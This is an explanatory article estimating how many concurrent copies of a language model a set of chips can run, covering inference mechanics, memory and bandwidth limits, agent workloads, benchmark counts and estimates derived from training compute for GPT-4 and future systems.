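# How many copies of an AI model can be run, and how much work they can do

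## What a copy of an AI model is, and why copies count as labour

Once a company has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model, it can run many copies of it at the same time, and each copy can do a separate piece of work. Duplicating the model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips, memory and electricity, so the supply of these determines how many copies can work at once. Forecasters estimate that number because it affects how much labour AI could add to an economy, or to a single field such as AI research, and how soon after training that labour could be available.

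The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which those operations use. Training produces the weights. The developer runs huge quantities of text and practice problems through the program and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that its output improves. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer can store them as a file. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

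A model takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how each token is processed. The program turns the token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers to get a probability for every token that might come next. When the model is writing, the program picks one of these, adds it to the text and repeats. Every token needs its own pass, so a text of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through the same weights. Each layer also stores a short record of the token for later passes to use. This store, called the KV cache, lets the hundredth word of an answer depend on the third. All users share the same weights, but each conversation has its own cache.

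A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation. A total in FLOP is an amount of computing, like litres of water, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, is a rate, like litres per second from a tap. The computing needed to train a model is an amount, which the research group Epoch AI takes to be 10^26 FLOP in a worked example. A chip doing 10^15 FLOP/s without pause would need 10^11 seconds for that, about 3,200 years; ten thousand such chips would need 116 days. Running a copy of the trained model, called inference, requires some number of FLOP/s for as long as the copy works. When it stops, the chips are free to run another.

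### The cost of one more worker

Training costs the same whether the developer then runs one copy or a million. If training costs T and running one copy for a year costs r, then N copies cost T + Nr for the year. Each extra copy adds only r, so the average cost per copy, T/N + r, falls towards r as N grows. By contrast, if raising and educating a worker costs e and the yearly wage is w, then N workers cost N(e + w) in their first year, and each extra worker adds e as well as w.

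The difference in time is just as large. A society that wants more engineers than it has people to train must wait about two decades for new people to be born and grow up. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, contrast the nine months of a human pregnancy with software, where a complete copy of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted program if the hardware is available. Most of the difficulty in estimating the number of copies comes from working out how much hardware is available.

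Because one training run serves every copy, developers can justify spending far more to train a model than anyone could spend to educate one person. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Epoch AI derives increasing returns to scale from this shared training, since developers can use extra chips to train better models as well as to run more copies.

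The sum above leaves out what an experienced employee knows about the firm, such as its clients, its habits and last year's mistakes. A new session of a language model starts with only what is in the weights, so someone has to supply this knowledge as text, and the model has to process that text every time it is needed. Although a copy needs no schooling, it often needs a long briefing, which is part of r.

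### Three meanings of "copy"

People use the word "copy" for three different things. The first is a duplicate of the weights file. A developer may keep many of these on disks, where they do no work. The second is a weight set, which is one full set of weights loaded into the memory of a group of chips and ready to process tokens. Epoch AI's figure of a few dozen GPUs is for one weight set. The third is a concurrent session, which is one independent stream of work at a given moment, with its own text and cache. Many sessions can share a weight set because inference reads the weights without changing them.

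The counts can differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a company's data centre has 3,000 chips, needs 30 of them for each weight set, and serves 100 sessions from each set. It is running one model, 100 weight sets and 10,000 sessions. Forecasts of 100 copies and of 10,000 copies could both describe this data centre, depending on whether a copy means a weight set or a session.

From here on, "copy" without qualification means a concurrent session. Labour is a flow of work, and the session is where the work happens.

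Philosophers have arrived at a similar unit while trying to say which part of a language model, if any, could be a mind. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the model (the abstract function defined by the architecture and weights) from the physical instance (the particular chips running it) and the virtual instance (the model as it runs in a single conversation). Conversations don't correspond one-to-one with hardware, because a GPU can process many conversations in parallel and one conversation can move between servers, with one forward pass in New York, the next in Texas and another in California. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even when different machines around the world hold it at different times.

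Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance because so much information flows forward within a conversation. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this continuity is too weak to make a persisting individual, and regards the apparent conversation partner as an illusion. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the partner to the thread of conversation-based memory, so the partner could survive a switch of model halfway through.

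Counting labour doesn't require settling this dispute. If a service hands a conversation from a standard model to a slower reasoning model, there is still one stream of work at any moment, and it counts as a copy of whichever model is processing it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways of framing an AI self. Two of them, a lineage and a character, have even less to do with labour because neither takes up space on a chip.

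### Hard cases

If a thousand people are using a chatbot and all of them are waiting for a reply, a thousand copies are at work, whether the sessions share one set of weights or are spread over ten. Usually, though, most users are reading or typing. If a reply takes 20 seconds to produce and the user then spends three minutes reading it and typing the next message, each session is active for 20 seconds in every 200, so the thousand users keep about a hundred copies busy.

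Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead counts AI systems as users meet them, so one model on one cluster that provides conversation for a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred individuals. This suits Shiller's subject, the moral and social weight of AI systems, and Shiller distinguishes it from measuring how much cognitive work is done. A virtual friend that talks for an hour a day counts as one individual but, averaged over the day, is only a twenty-fourth of a working copy. Shiller's projection that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s is therefore not an estimate of how many copies will be working at once.

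An agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps, using tools and its own earlier output, and it can start further sessions to do parts of the job. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. Their concern is legal liability, so their answer depends on goals. A penalty deters only if it falls on everything that shares the wrongdoer's aims, so all eighteen could count as a single agent. For labour, the count is the number of streams running. If an agent starts ten sub-agents and keeps working, there are eleven copies, or ten if it stops to wait for their reports. Sub-agents that run on a smaller, cheaper model are copies of that model and belong in a separate count.

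The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, cited by Arbel and colleagues, says the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. One user's request can therefore use as many copies as a hundred ordinary conversations, so the number of users is a poor guide to the number of copies.

A session that pauses while a tool runs is harder to classify. Suppose an agent writes a program, starts the tests and waits ten minutes for the results. During the wait it processes no tokens, so the chips can work on other sessions, but its cache may still take up memory that another session could use. When measuring labour, it makes sense to count a session only while it is processing tokens, so an agent that does this for 40 minutes of each hour is on average two thirds of a copy. Comparisons between copies and staff need care, because an office would count a programmer waiting for the same tests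 as a whole employee, and a company can have many more agents open than copies working.

### Copyable workers before language models

The idea that software workers could be copied like any other software predates the AI models that now make it of practical interest. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) explored it for uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as the original person would. Hanson pointed out that uploads would not have to grow up or train for a profession before working. Their population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided that someone paid for the hardware.

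Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who receives an offer to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, perhaps even if it had to borrow money for its own hardware. Uploads who reason this way keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept. The number of lawyers rises, but many of the original lawyers lose their work, and a large fraction of the profession may be copies of one person. Hanson expected training an upload in a new trade to be like developing software, where the seller recovers the initial cost by charging more for each copy than it costs to make. He also saw limits to this process, since labour markets take time to absorb new workers and a large family of near-identical copies could be at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity.

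In 2001 Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* put copyable labour into a standard growth model. Output is Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson changes the standard model by setting L = H + U, which adds machine labour U to human labour H. Investors build machine workers when the wage a machine can earn justifies its price, and from then on wages fall along with the price of computers.

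With computer prices halving every two years and parameter values that Hanson called conservative, the model economy grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers and by 45% with them. Its doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. If some jobs remain open only to humans, so that human labour has an exponent of 0.05 instead of the original 0.25, the economy doubles in 27 months. These results rest on the strong assumption that new machine workers are available instantly and in whatever number investors will pay for.

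In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered workers that an employer can delete as well as copy. The employer could save an emulated brain at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to free the computing power for the next. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Emulated people might object to deletion, but Shulman argued that groups willing to accept it would outcompete the others. As in Hanson's account, copying continues until falling wages meet the rising rent on computing hardware. A talk from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the copying argument to intelligent software in general. Copying and deleting in this way is routine with language models.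 Every session starts from the same saved weights, and the operator can discard the session's cache when the job is done.

In a passage of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists duplicability among the advantages of digital minds. One can quickly make as many exact copies as the available hardware can hold. Identical copies with a common goal would also avoid much of the inefficiency of human organisations, and a billion of them might pool what they had learned every hour. Bostrom used the term collective superintelligence for a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, such a system improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on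 tasks that split into parts. The guide gives finding a fact on the internet as an example of a task that suits it less well. Ten people searching side by side would find the fact only a bit faster than one, whereas one person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster.

Labour is harder to estimate for language models than for emulated brains. An emulation of a lawyer's brain is a lawyer by construction, so each emulation counts as one worker, but how much of a person's work one language model session can do has to be measured. Each emulation's hardware also holds one brain, while sessions of a language model share their weights, so the hardware needed per session depends on how many run together.

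The calculation still works the same way. In one example from his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. Dividing the available computing capacity by what one copy needs gives the number of copies that can run. For a newly trained AI model, one large stock of machines must already exist, because the model was trained on it. The question is then how many copies can work on those chips at once.

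## What limits the number of copies a set of chips can run

A set of chips can run only as many copies of a language model as its arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth allow. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chips move numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Which limit is reached first depends on how much text each copy works with, how fast it has to write, and how many copies share one set of weights.

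### How a server produces text

Suppose a user sends a request of 8,000 tokens and gets a reply of 1,000. In the first stage, prefill, the server passes all 8,000 input tokens through the model's layers in parallel, since it already has the whole input, and stores the results in the session's KV cache. In the second stage, decode, the server generates one token per pass, so the reply takes 1,000 passes in succession, and each pass reads the whole cache.

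The weights and caches sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an AI chip. The arithmetic circuits have room for only a small part of a large model at a time, so the chip must fetch the weights from HBM again for every pass. This hardly matters during prefill, because each fetch serves thousands of tokens. During decode, a chip serving only one session fetches the weights to produce a single token, and its circuits are idle most of the time.

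Servers avoid this waste by batching. They take the next token from each of many sessions, fetch a layer's weights once, and apply them to all those tokens before moving to the next layer. The number of sessions in the batch is the number of copies running on that set of weights.

### Arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

The limits are easiest to compare on a particular machine. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips. The rack is rated at 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers. It has 13.4 terabytes (TB) of HBM, which it can read at 576 TB per second.

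Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, for each weight used. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, meaning that many of its weights form separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. Each token uses 32 billion weights, called the active parameters, so processing it takes 64 billion FLOP.

Attention, the operation that compares the current token with all the earlier ones, adds to this. The number of arithmetic operations it needs per token is 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers. d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and the value, the two lists of numbers that represent each earlier token, and heads is the number of parallel comparisons within a layer. Only the context length changes from one request to the next. A token that follows 100,000 others needs ten times as much attention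 arithmetic as one that follows 10,000, so the attention arithmetic for reading a whole text grows with the square of its length.

Memory capacity is a separate limit. At half a byte per weight, the weights of Kimi K2.6 take 500 gigabytes (GB), while the cache for a session of 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes (MB). Dividing the memory left after loading one copy of the weights by the cache per session shows that the rack can hold about 46,000 sessions. At 128,000 tokens per session, each cache takes about 4.5 GB and the number falls to 2,900.

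Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue that the standard way of analysing chip performance misses the limit set by memory capacity because it considers only arithmetic and bandwidth. Once a chip's memory is full, it can't take another session, even if it has arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth to spare. Coding agents are especially likely to reach this limit because their contexts can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes pass a million.

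Cache size also depends on the model's design. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed record of each token, which makes its cache much smaller but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic during decode.

Bandwidth limits the speed of decode. In each pass, the rack has to read the weights (W) and the cache of every session in the batch (c each), so a pass with B sessions takes at least (W + B × c) divided by the bandwidth. Reading the weights takes 868 microseconds, and reading one session's cache takes about half a microsecond.

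The first copy needs 500 GB of memory for the weights, while the second adds only 280 MB for its cache. The second also adds very little reading time, although for about the first hundred sessions the saving is smaller than the formula implies. A small batch uses only some of the experts, so each new session makes the rack read weights it would otherwise have skipped.

The gain from batching ends because copies share only the weights. The chips must read a separate cache and process separate tokens for each copy, and as the batch grows, this work eventually takes longer than the fixed time needed to read the weights.

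Spreading a model over many chips also adds overhead, because the chips have to exchange partial results at every layer. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

### Number against speed

Epoch AI combines the limits for a batch of B sessions, each with an 8,000-token input and a 1,000-token reply. Each session needs about 1 millisecond (ms) of arithmetic for prefill and 0.5 ms for decode. Reading the weights from memory a thousand times takes about 870 ms for the whole batch, and reading the caches adds 0.5 ms per session. A server can do the arithmetic and the memory reads at the same time by working on one batch's prefill during another's decode, which is called chunked prefill. The batch then takes either 1.5B ms for arithmetic or about 870 + 0.5B ms for reading, whichever is longer. The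 two times are equal at about 870 sessions.

These equations give the following results for the rack before any allowance for inefficiency.

| Copies on the rack | Time for each to write 1,000 tokens | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 940 | 374,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 s | 133 | 667,000 |
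| 19,000 | 28.5 s | 35 | 667,000 |

Going from 100 copies to 870 multiplies total output by six and slows each copy by only 30%. Beyond 870, the arithmetic circuits are fully occupied, so doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each. The rack can run more copies at lower speeds until its memory fills up, so an estimate of how many it can run has to start from the slowest speed users will accept. Epoch AI chose 35 tokens a second, about 26 English words, which was close to what several commercial services delivered in spring 2026.

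A simpler estimate, dividing the rack's rated arithmetic speed by what one copy needs to write 35 tokens a second, gives 320,000 copies, about seventeen times the number in the last row of the table. Most of the error comes from ignoring prefill, since with these request lengths the model processes nine input tokens for every one it writes. The rest comes from attention, which makes up nearly half of all the arithmetic.

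Speculative decoding can raise output further. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. This takes more arithmetic but fewer passes over the weights, so it helps only while bandwidth is the limit. According to Epoch AI, the best methods triple decode output at a given batch size, but they don't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is between 1.6 and 2 times. The best batch size also falls, because the extra checking makes arithmetic the limit at a smaller batch size.

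Real servers perform well below what the equations predict. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6, and found that it had overestimated performance fivefold on average. It brought the predictions into line with the tests by setting utilisation (the share of a chip's rated speed that a workload achieves) at 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth, and by adding a fixed delay of 5 ms to every pass.

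Without speculative decoding, that delay alone limits a copy to 200 tokens a second, so it can't reach the speeds near the top of the table. The low bandwidth figure also raises the best batch size. When the equations include both utilisation figures, arithmetic becomes the limit at around 4,500 sessions instead of 870, again without speculative decoding.

After these corrections, Epoch AI puts the rack's output at 400,000 tokens a second, enough for about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens a second. The copies' caches would take 3 to 4 TB in total, so memory capacity isn't the limit. The estimate is partly extrapolated, because even the highest-throughput tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

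Epoch AI then applied the method to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.46 million, to compare the world's supply of tokens with demand. With 8,000-token inputs, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 165 copies per chip if each copy generates 35 tokens a second. The total falls to 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000-token inputs, enough for 50 copies per chip, and to 500 million with 128,000-token inputs, enough for about 4.

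With an input sixteen times as long and a reply of the same length, the chips can therefore run only a fortieth as many copies. The main reason is that the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length. At 8,000 tokens, the prefill arithmetic takes about 0.7 ms for the weights and 0.3 ms for attention. At 128,000 tokens, it takes 11 ms for the weights and nearly 80 ms for attention.

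### What agents change

The estimate of four copies per chip assumes that every request is new, but agents mostly resend the same text. After each step, the program that runs the agent adds the latest tool result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, so the input keeps growing while most replies stay short. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the agent sessions of MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

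The most detailed public record of such traffic comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, collected over 8,000 sessions from colleagues who used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and built a benchmark from 393 of those sessions. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

A server that discarded the cache after each reply would have to process 142,000 tokens to write those 444. vLLM (2026), an open-source serving software project, reports that servers can reuse more than 96% of their input from earlier steps. If the server keeps the caches, it has only about 5,700 new tokens to process. This cuts prefill work by a factor of roughly 25 and removes most of the long-input penalty in Epoch AI's estimate.

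The server has to store every agent's cache between steps. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, on eight B300 chips and on eight B200 chips, which have two thirds as much memory. The B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and ran 384 sessions, while the B200s had room for 22 million and ran 196, or about 112,000 tokens per session in both cases. The B300s ran almost twice as many sessions with only 1.5 times as much memory because the weights take up the same space on either set of chips, which leaves the extra memory for cache.

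The B200s were already short of HBM at that load. They had 73% of the input cached in HBM, compared with 91% on the B300s, and had to fetch nearly 20% from the server's ordinary memory, which is larger and slower. Moving caches there, known as offloading, is usually worthwhile for long texts. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. Offloading can also free HBM for another session while an agent waits for a slow tool.

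Reuse works only if the next request goes to chips that can read the cache quickly. The vLLM team found that sending each request to the least busy chip did worse than always returning a session to the same chip, because moving the caches used up memory that other sessions needed.

Reuse can also fail without obvious signs. In one test, AMD's serving software found most of the reusable text but discarded it because another part of the stored record was missing. A fix raised reuse from 5.6% to 96%. NVIDIA's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* reports that combining cache-aware routing, speculative decoding and offloading roughly tripled output per chip for Kimi K2.5, with agent contexts of about 200,000 tokens.

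### Measured counts

Several groups have counted how many sessions real systems can serve. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark for this in June 2026. It replays recorded coding sessions, with inputs averaging 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system misses a target for speed or for the wait before the first token (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). According to NVIDIA's account of the results, systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the slowest target served 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, an older chip. The figures per megawatt of power drawn by the chips were 61,400 and 2,600.

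Accounts differ on that slowest target. Artificial Analysis and a second NVIDIA article put it at 20 tokens a second, but the article that contains the counts gives 30. Artificial Analysis has since changed the benchmark, and its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now calls for a curve of total output against the speed of each request, with no maximum number of agents.

AgentX also replays recorded sessions, including the pauses while tools run and the sub-agents that a session starts. It measures each system for an hour at each of several loads and sets no minimum speed. From these results, the vLLM team picked the setting with the highest output for each of three models, considering only settings where at least nine in ten requests ran faster than 50 tokens a second.

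In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the research centre imec gave agents 64 real coding tasks on rented hardware. Eight B300 chips served 16 sessions of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and eight B200 chips served 24 sessions of the smaller GLM-5.2. With 16 sessions, Kimi K3 produced 122 tokens a second in total, or about 8 per session, and GLM-5.2 produced 170, or about 11 per session. The median task took 38 minutes with Kimi K3 and 26 with GLM-5.2.

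The table lists these alongside NVIDIA's MLPerf results from November 2026 and an earlier result from the cloud company CoreWeave, whose test did not involve agents. The figure for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip, is provisional.

| Source | Model | Chips | Sessions per chip | Tokens per second for each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, no agents | DeepSeek-R1 | about 68 | 240 | 27 |
| NVIDIA, on AA-AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 57.5 | at least 20 or 30 |
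| NVIDIA, on AA-AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | 1.4 | at least 20 or 30 |
| vLLM, on AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 GB300 | 21 | 58 |
| vLLM, on AgentX | MiniMax M3 | 2 B300 | 12 | 74 |
| vLLM, on AgentX | Kimi K3 | 16 GB300 | 3 | 63 |
| imec | GLM-5.2 | 8 B200 | 3 | 11 (with 16 users) |
| imec | Kimi K3 | 8 B300 | 2 | 8 |
| NVIDIA, on MLPerf | Kimi K3 | 48 GB300 | 1 | 56 |
| NVIDIA, on MLPerf | Kimi K3 | 32 Vera Rubin | 32 | 50 |

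CoreWeave's result of about 6,500 tokens a second per chip gives some support to the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's total for 8,000-token inputs is about 5,800 tokens a second per chip. The models and prompts differ, so the agreement is only rough.

Much of the spread among the agent tests comes from differences in text length and required speed. For example, the table lists two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 chips, one with 57.5 sessions per chip and one with 21. The test with 57.5 sessions used much shorter inputs and required at most half the speed.

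The tests also count different things. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* defines concurrency as the number of agent clients, whether or not they are processing tokens. The median pause between steps is just under four seconds, and writing 444 tokens at 58 tokens a second takes nearly eight. An agent with these figures would be working about two thirds of the time, so 21 clients per chip would amount to about 14 copies in the sense used here, plus any sub-agents running alongside them.

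Memory is tightest when a large model runs on a small system. The weights of Kimi K3 take 1.4 TB, which leaves almost no room for caches in the 1.5 TB of an eight-chip B200 server. So imec moved to B300s, where eight chips have 2.3 TB, leaving about 110 GB per chip for caches. A 72-chip GB300 rack has the same memory per chip, but spreading one copy of the weights across the whole rack would leave nearly 270 GB per chip free.

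Software accounts for much of the rest. In the June test, NVIDIA submitted the settings for the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis chose the H200 settings itself and warned that they might leave more room for improvement. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, chips of the H200's generation run Kimi K3 badly partly because nobody has written the specialised code they need. Small changes can matter a great deal even on newer chips. The vLLM team raised the output of DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s by up to 93% by limiting how much of a long prefill the server could process in one step, so that short requests no longer had to queue behind it.

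The minimum speed can also make one chip look much better than another. In NVIDIA's figures for Kimi K3, Vera Rubin runs 32 times as many sessions per chip as GB300 at 50 tokens a second or more. The vLLM team had already run three sessions per GB300 at a similar speed, though it used different recorded sessions and measured speed differently. GB300s probably can't serve this model to many users at once much faster than 50 tokens a second, so that minimum would leave them little room to batch. SemiAnalysis' *Exploring Agentic Workloads* includes runs in which GB300 systems served up to 336 sessions of Kimi K3. At a lower minimum speed, the gap between the two chips would probably be much smaller.

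## How the hardware used for training sets a minimum number of copies

The total number of copies that can run depends on the number of sessions per chip and the number of chips. For a newly trained model, the training hardware sets a minimum. If the developer can switch those chips to inference, it can run at least as many copies as they support, and any other chips it owns or rents would add to that number. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) uses training compute in this way to estimate a minimum number of copies.

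### Deriving the number

During training, the program passes each token forward through the model as it does in inference, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. It then compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, or about 4 per active parameter. Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

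If the training run lasts T seconds, the chips perform 6ND/T FLOP/s on average. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2Ns FLOP/s. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of copies:

copies = (6ND/T) ÷ (2Ns) = 3D/(sT)

The number of parameters cancels out of the estimate of how many copies the training chips can run. A larger model needs more arithmetic for every token it writes, but it also needed more for every token of training, so its developer must have had more chips to finish training in the same time. This helps outsiders, who often have to guess how many parameters a leading model has.

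Counting tokens instead of FLOP gives the same formula. During training, the chips processed D/T tokens a second. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as processing one in inference, so the same chips can run inference on 3D/T tokens a second. If each copy processes s tokens a second, the chips can run 3D/(sT) copies.

For a given amount of training, the length of the run determines how many chips the developer needs. A developer that takes twice as long needs only half as many chips, so it can run only half as many copies on those chips when training finishes.

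So far the formula treats the chips as equally efficient at both jobs. They usually achieve a smaller share of their rated speed in inference, because a copy writing one token at a time leaves the arithmetic circuits waiting for memory. The full formula includes a correction for this:

copies = 3D/(sT) × (inference utilisation ÷ training utilisation)

### The result for GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the usual example. Outside estimates put its training at about 13 trillion tokens over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds. For the speed of each copy, 13 tokens a second is a reasonable choice. It amounts to about ten English words, and it is close to what users got at the time. Steinhardt measured about 8 tokens a second in early April 2023 and cites tracking data that soon afterwards showed 12. With these numbers, the cluster could run

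3 × 13 trillion ÷ (13 × 8.2 million) ≈ 365,000 copies

before the correction for utilisation.

The token count fits with other estimates for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the model's training at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Benjamin Todd's *How much AI inference can we do?* uses 280 billion active parameters. Dividing the FLOP by six times the parameters gives about 12 trillion tokens. This agreement is only mild support for the token count, since all of these figures come from outside OpenAI and may share sources.

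Todd also gives the figures needed to correct the estimate of 365,000 copies. SemiAnalysis estimated that a group of 128 A100s, the NVIDIA chips of GPT-4's generation, could produce a million GPT-4 tokens for $4.90. At a rental price of $1 per chip per hour, that implies 26 million tokens an hour, or nearly 60 per chip per second. The A100's rated arithmetic speed would allow about 560. Utilisation is therefore about 10% in inference, compared with about 33% in training. Multiplying 365,000 by 10/33 gives about 110,000 copies.

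The same result can be calculated from the number of chips. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s. At 60 tokens a second each, those chips would produce 1.44 million tokens a second, enough for 110,000 copies at 13 tokens a second. This calculation doesn't use the number of training tokens or the length of the training run, but it relies on the same SemiAnalysis estimate of inference speed.

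Both routes leave out the text that copies have to read. Todd's rule of thumb is to add input and output tokens, so s in the formula has to include both. If a copy takes in eight new tokens for each one it writes, as in Epoch AI's example of 8,000-token inputs and 1,000-token replies, it processes 117 tokens a second to write 13. The uncorrected count then drops from 365,000 to about 41,000.

The utilisation correction is smaller in that case because chips process input much more efficiently than output. One commenter on Todd's article estimated that chips reach 50% to 75% of their rated speed on input tokens. At 50% for input and 10% for output, the 24,000 A100s could run about 40,000 copies of GPT-4. The realistic minimum for GPT-4 is therefore about 40,000 to 110,000 copies, depending on how much each copy has to read.

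### Whether the copies fit in memory

The formula only counts arithmetic, so it could give more copies than the cluster's memory can hold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. At two bytes per parameter, one set of weights takes 3.6 TB. NVIDIA sold the A100 with 40 or 80 GB of memory, so 24,000 of them hold 960 or 1,920 TB. That is enough for about 270 or 530 sets of weights if no memory is set aside for caches.

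In practice there would be fewer weight sets, about 190 if the cluster is divided into groups of 128 chips, as in the SemiAnalysis estimate. If 110,000 copies shared them, each set would serve nearly 600 copies. After loading the weights, a group has about 1.5 TB free if its chips are the version with less memory and 6.6 TB if they are the version with more, which leaves 2.6 or 11 GB for each copy's cache. Kimi K2.6 needs only 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, although its design compresses the cache and GPT-4's may not. At that length, GPT-4's cache would have to be about nine times as large as Kimi's to fill even the chips with less memory. So for conversations of a few thousand tokens, arithmetic and bandwidth probably limit the number of copies before memory capacity does.

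### Copies at once and copy-years

Some published estimates give the number of copies that can run at once. Others give the amount of work a developer could get by using as many FLOP for inference as it used for training. The unit for this work is the copy-year, which is one copy running for a year.

Training takes 6ND FLOP and generating a token takes 2N FLOP, so the training compute is enough to generate 3D tokens. For GPT-4 that is 39 trillion tokens, which a single copy writing 13 tokens a second would take about 95,000 years to produce. Dividing these 95,000 copy-years by the length of the training run, 95 days or 0.26 years, gives 365,000 copies that can run at once, before the utilisation correction.

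The two figures are equal only if training takes exactly a year. Frontier training runs have more often lasted around 100 days, and for a 100-day run the number of copies at once is 3.65 times the number of copy-years.

A total in copy-years doesn't show how soon the work would be finished. The cluster that did the training would take as long as the training took to perform the same number of FLOP again, or longer if utilisation is lower. Making each copy faster doesn't shorten this time, because the chips can then run fewer copies at once.

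In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an AI system could be run with the compute used to train it. He considered the first system able to do roughly any intellectual task that a person can do remotely, and supposed that it would arrive around 2036. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. The training compute would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which Karnofsky describes as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could run over a billion copies at once.

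Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. He did not derive them from a particular model's parameters and training text, so no terms cancel, and the result depends directly on two uncertain numbers. For a language model that processes 500 tokens a minute, 10^14 FLOP/s corresponds to 6 trillion active parameters. Spending 10^30 FLOP on training a model of that size would take about 28 quadrillion tokens, roughly 2,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. This amount of training data accounts for most of the very large number of copies.

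Steinhardt started from an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Training it took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and running it takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the training compute would be enough to run it for about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt converted this into 3,400 years of work by assuming that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute.

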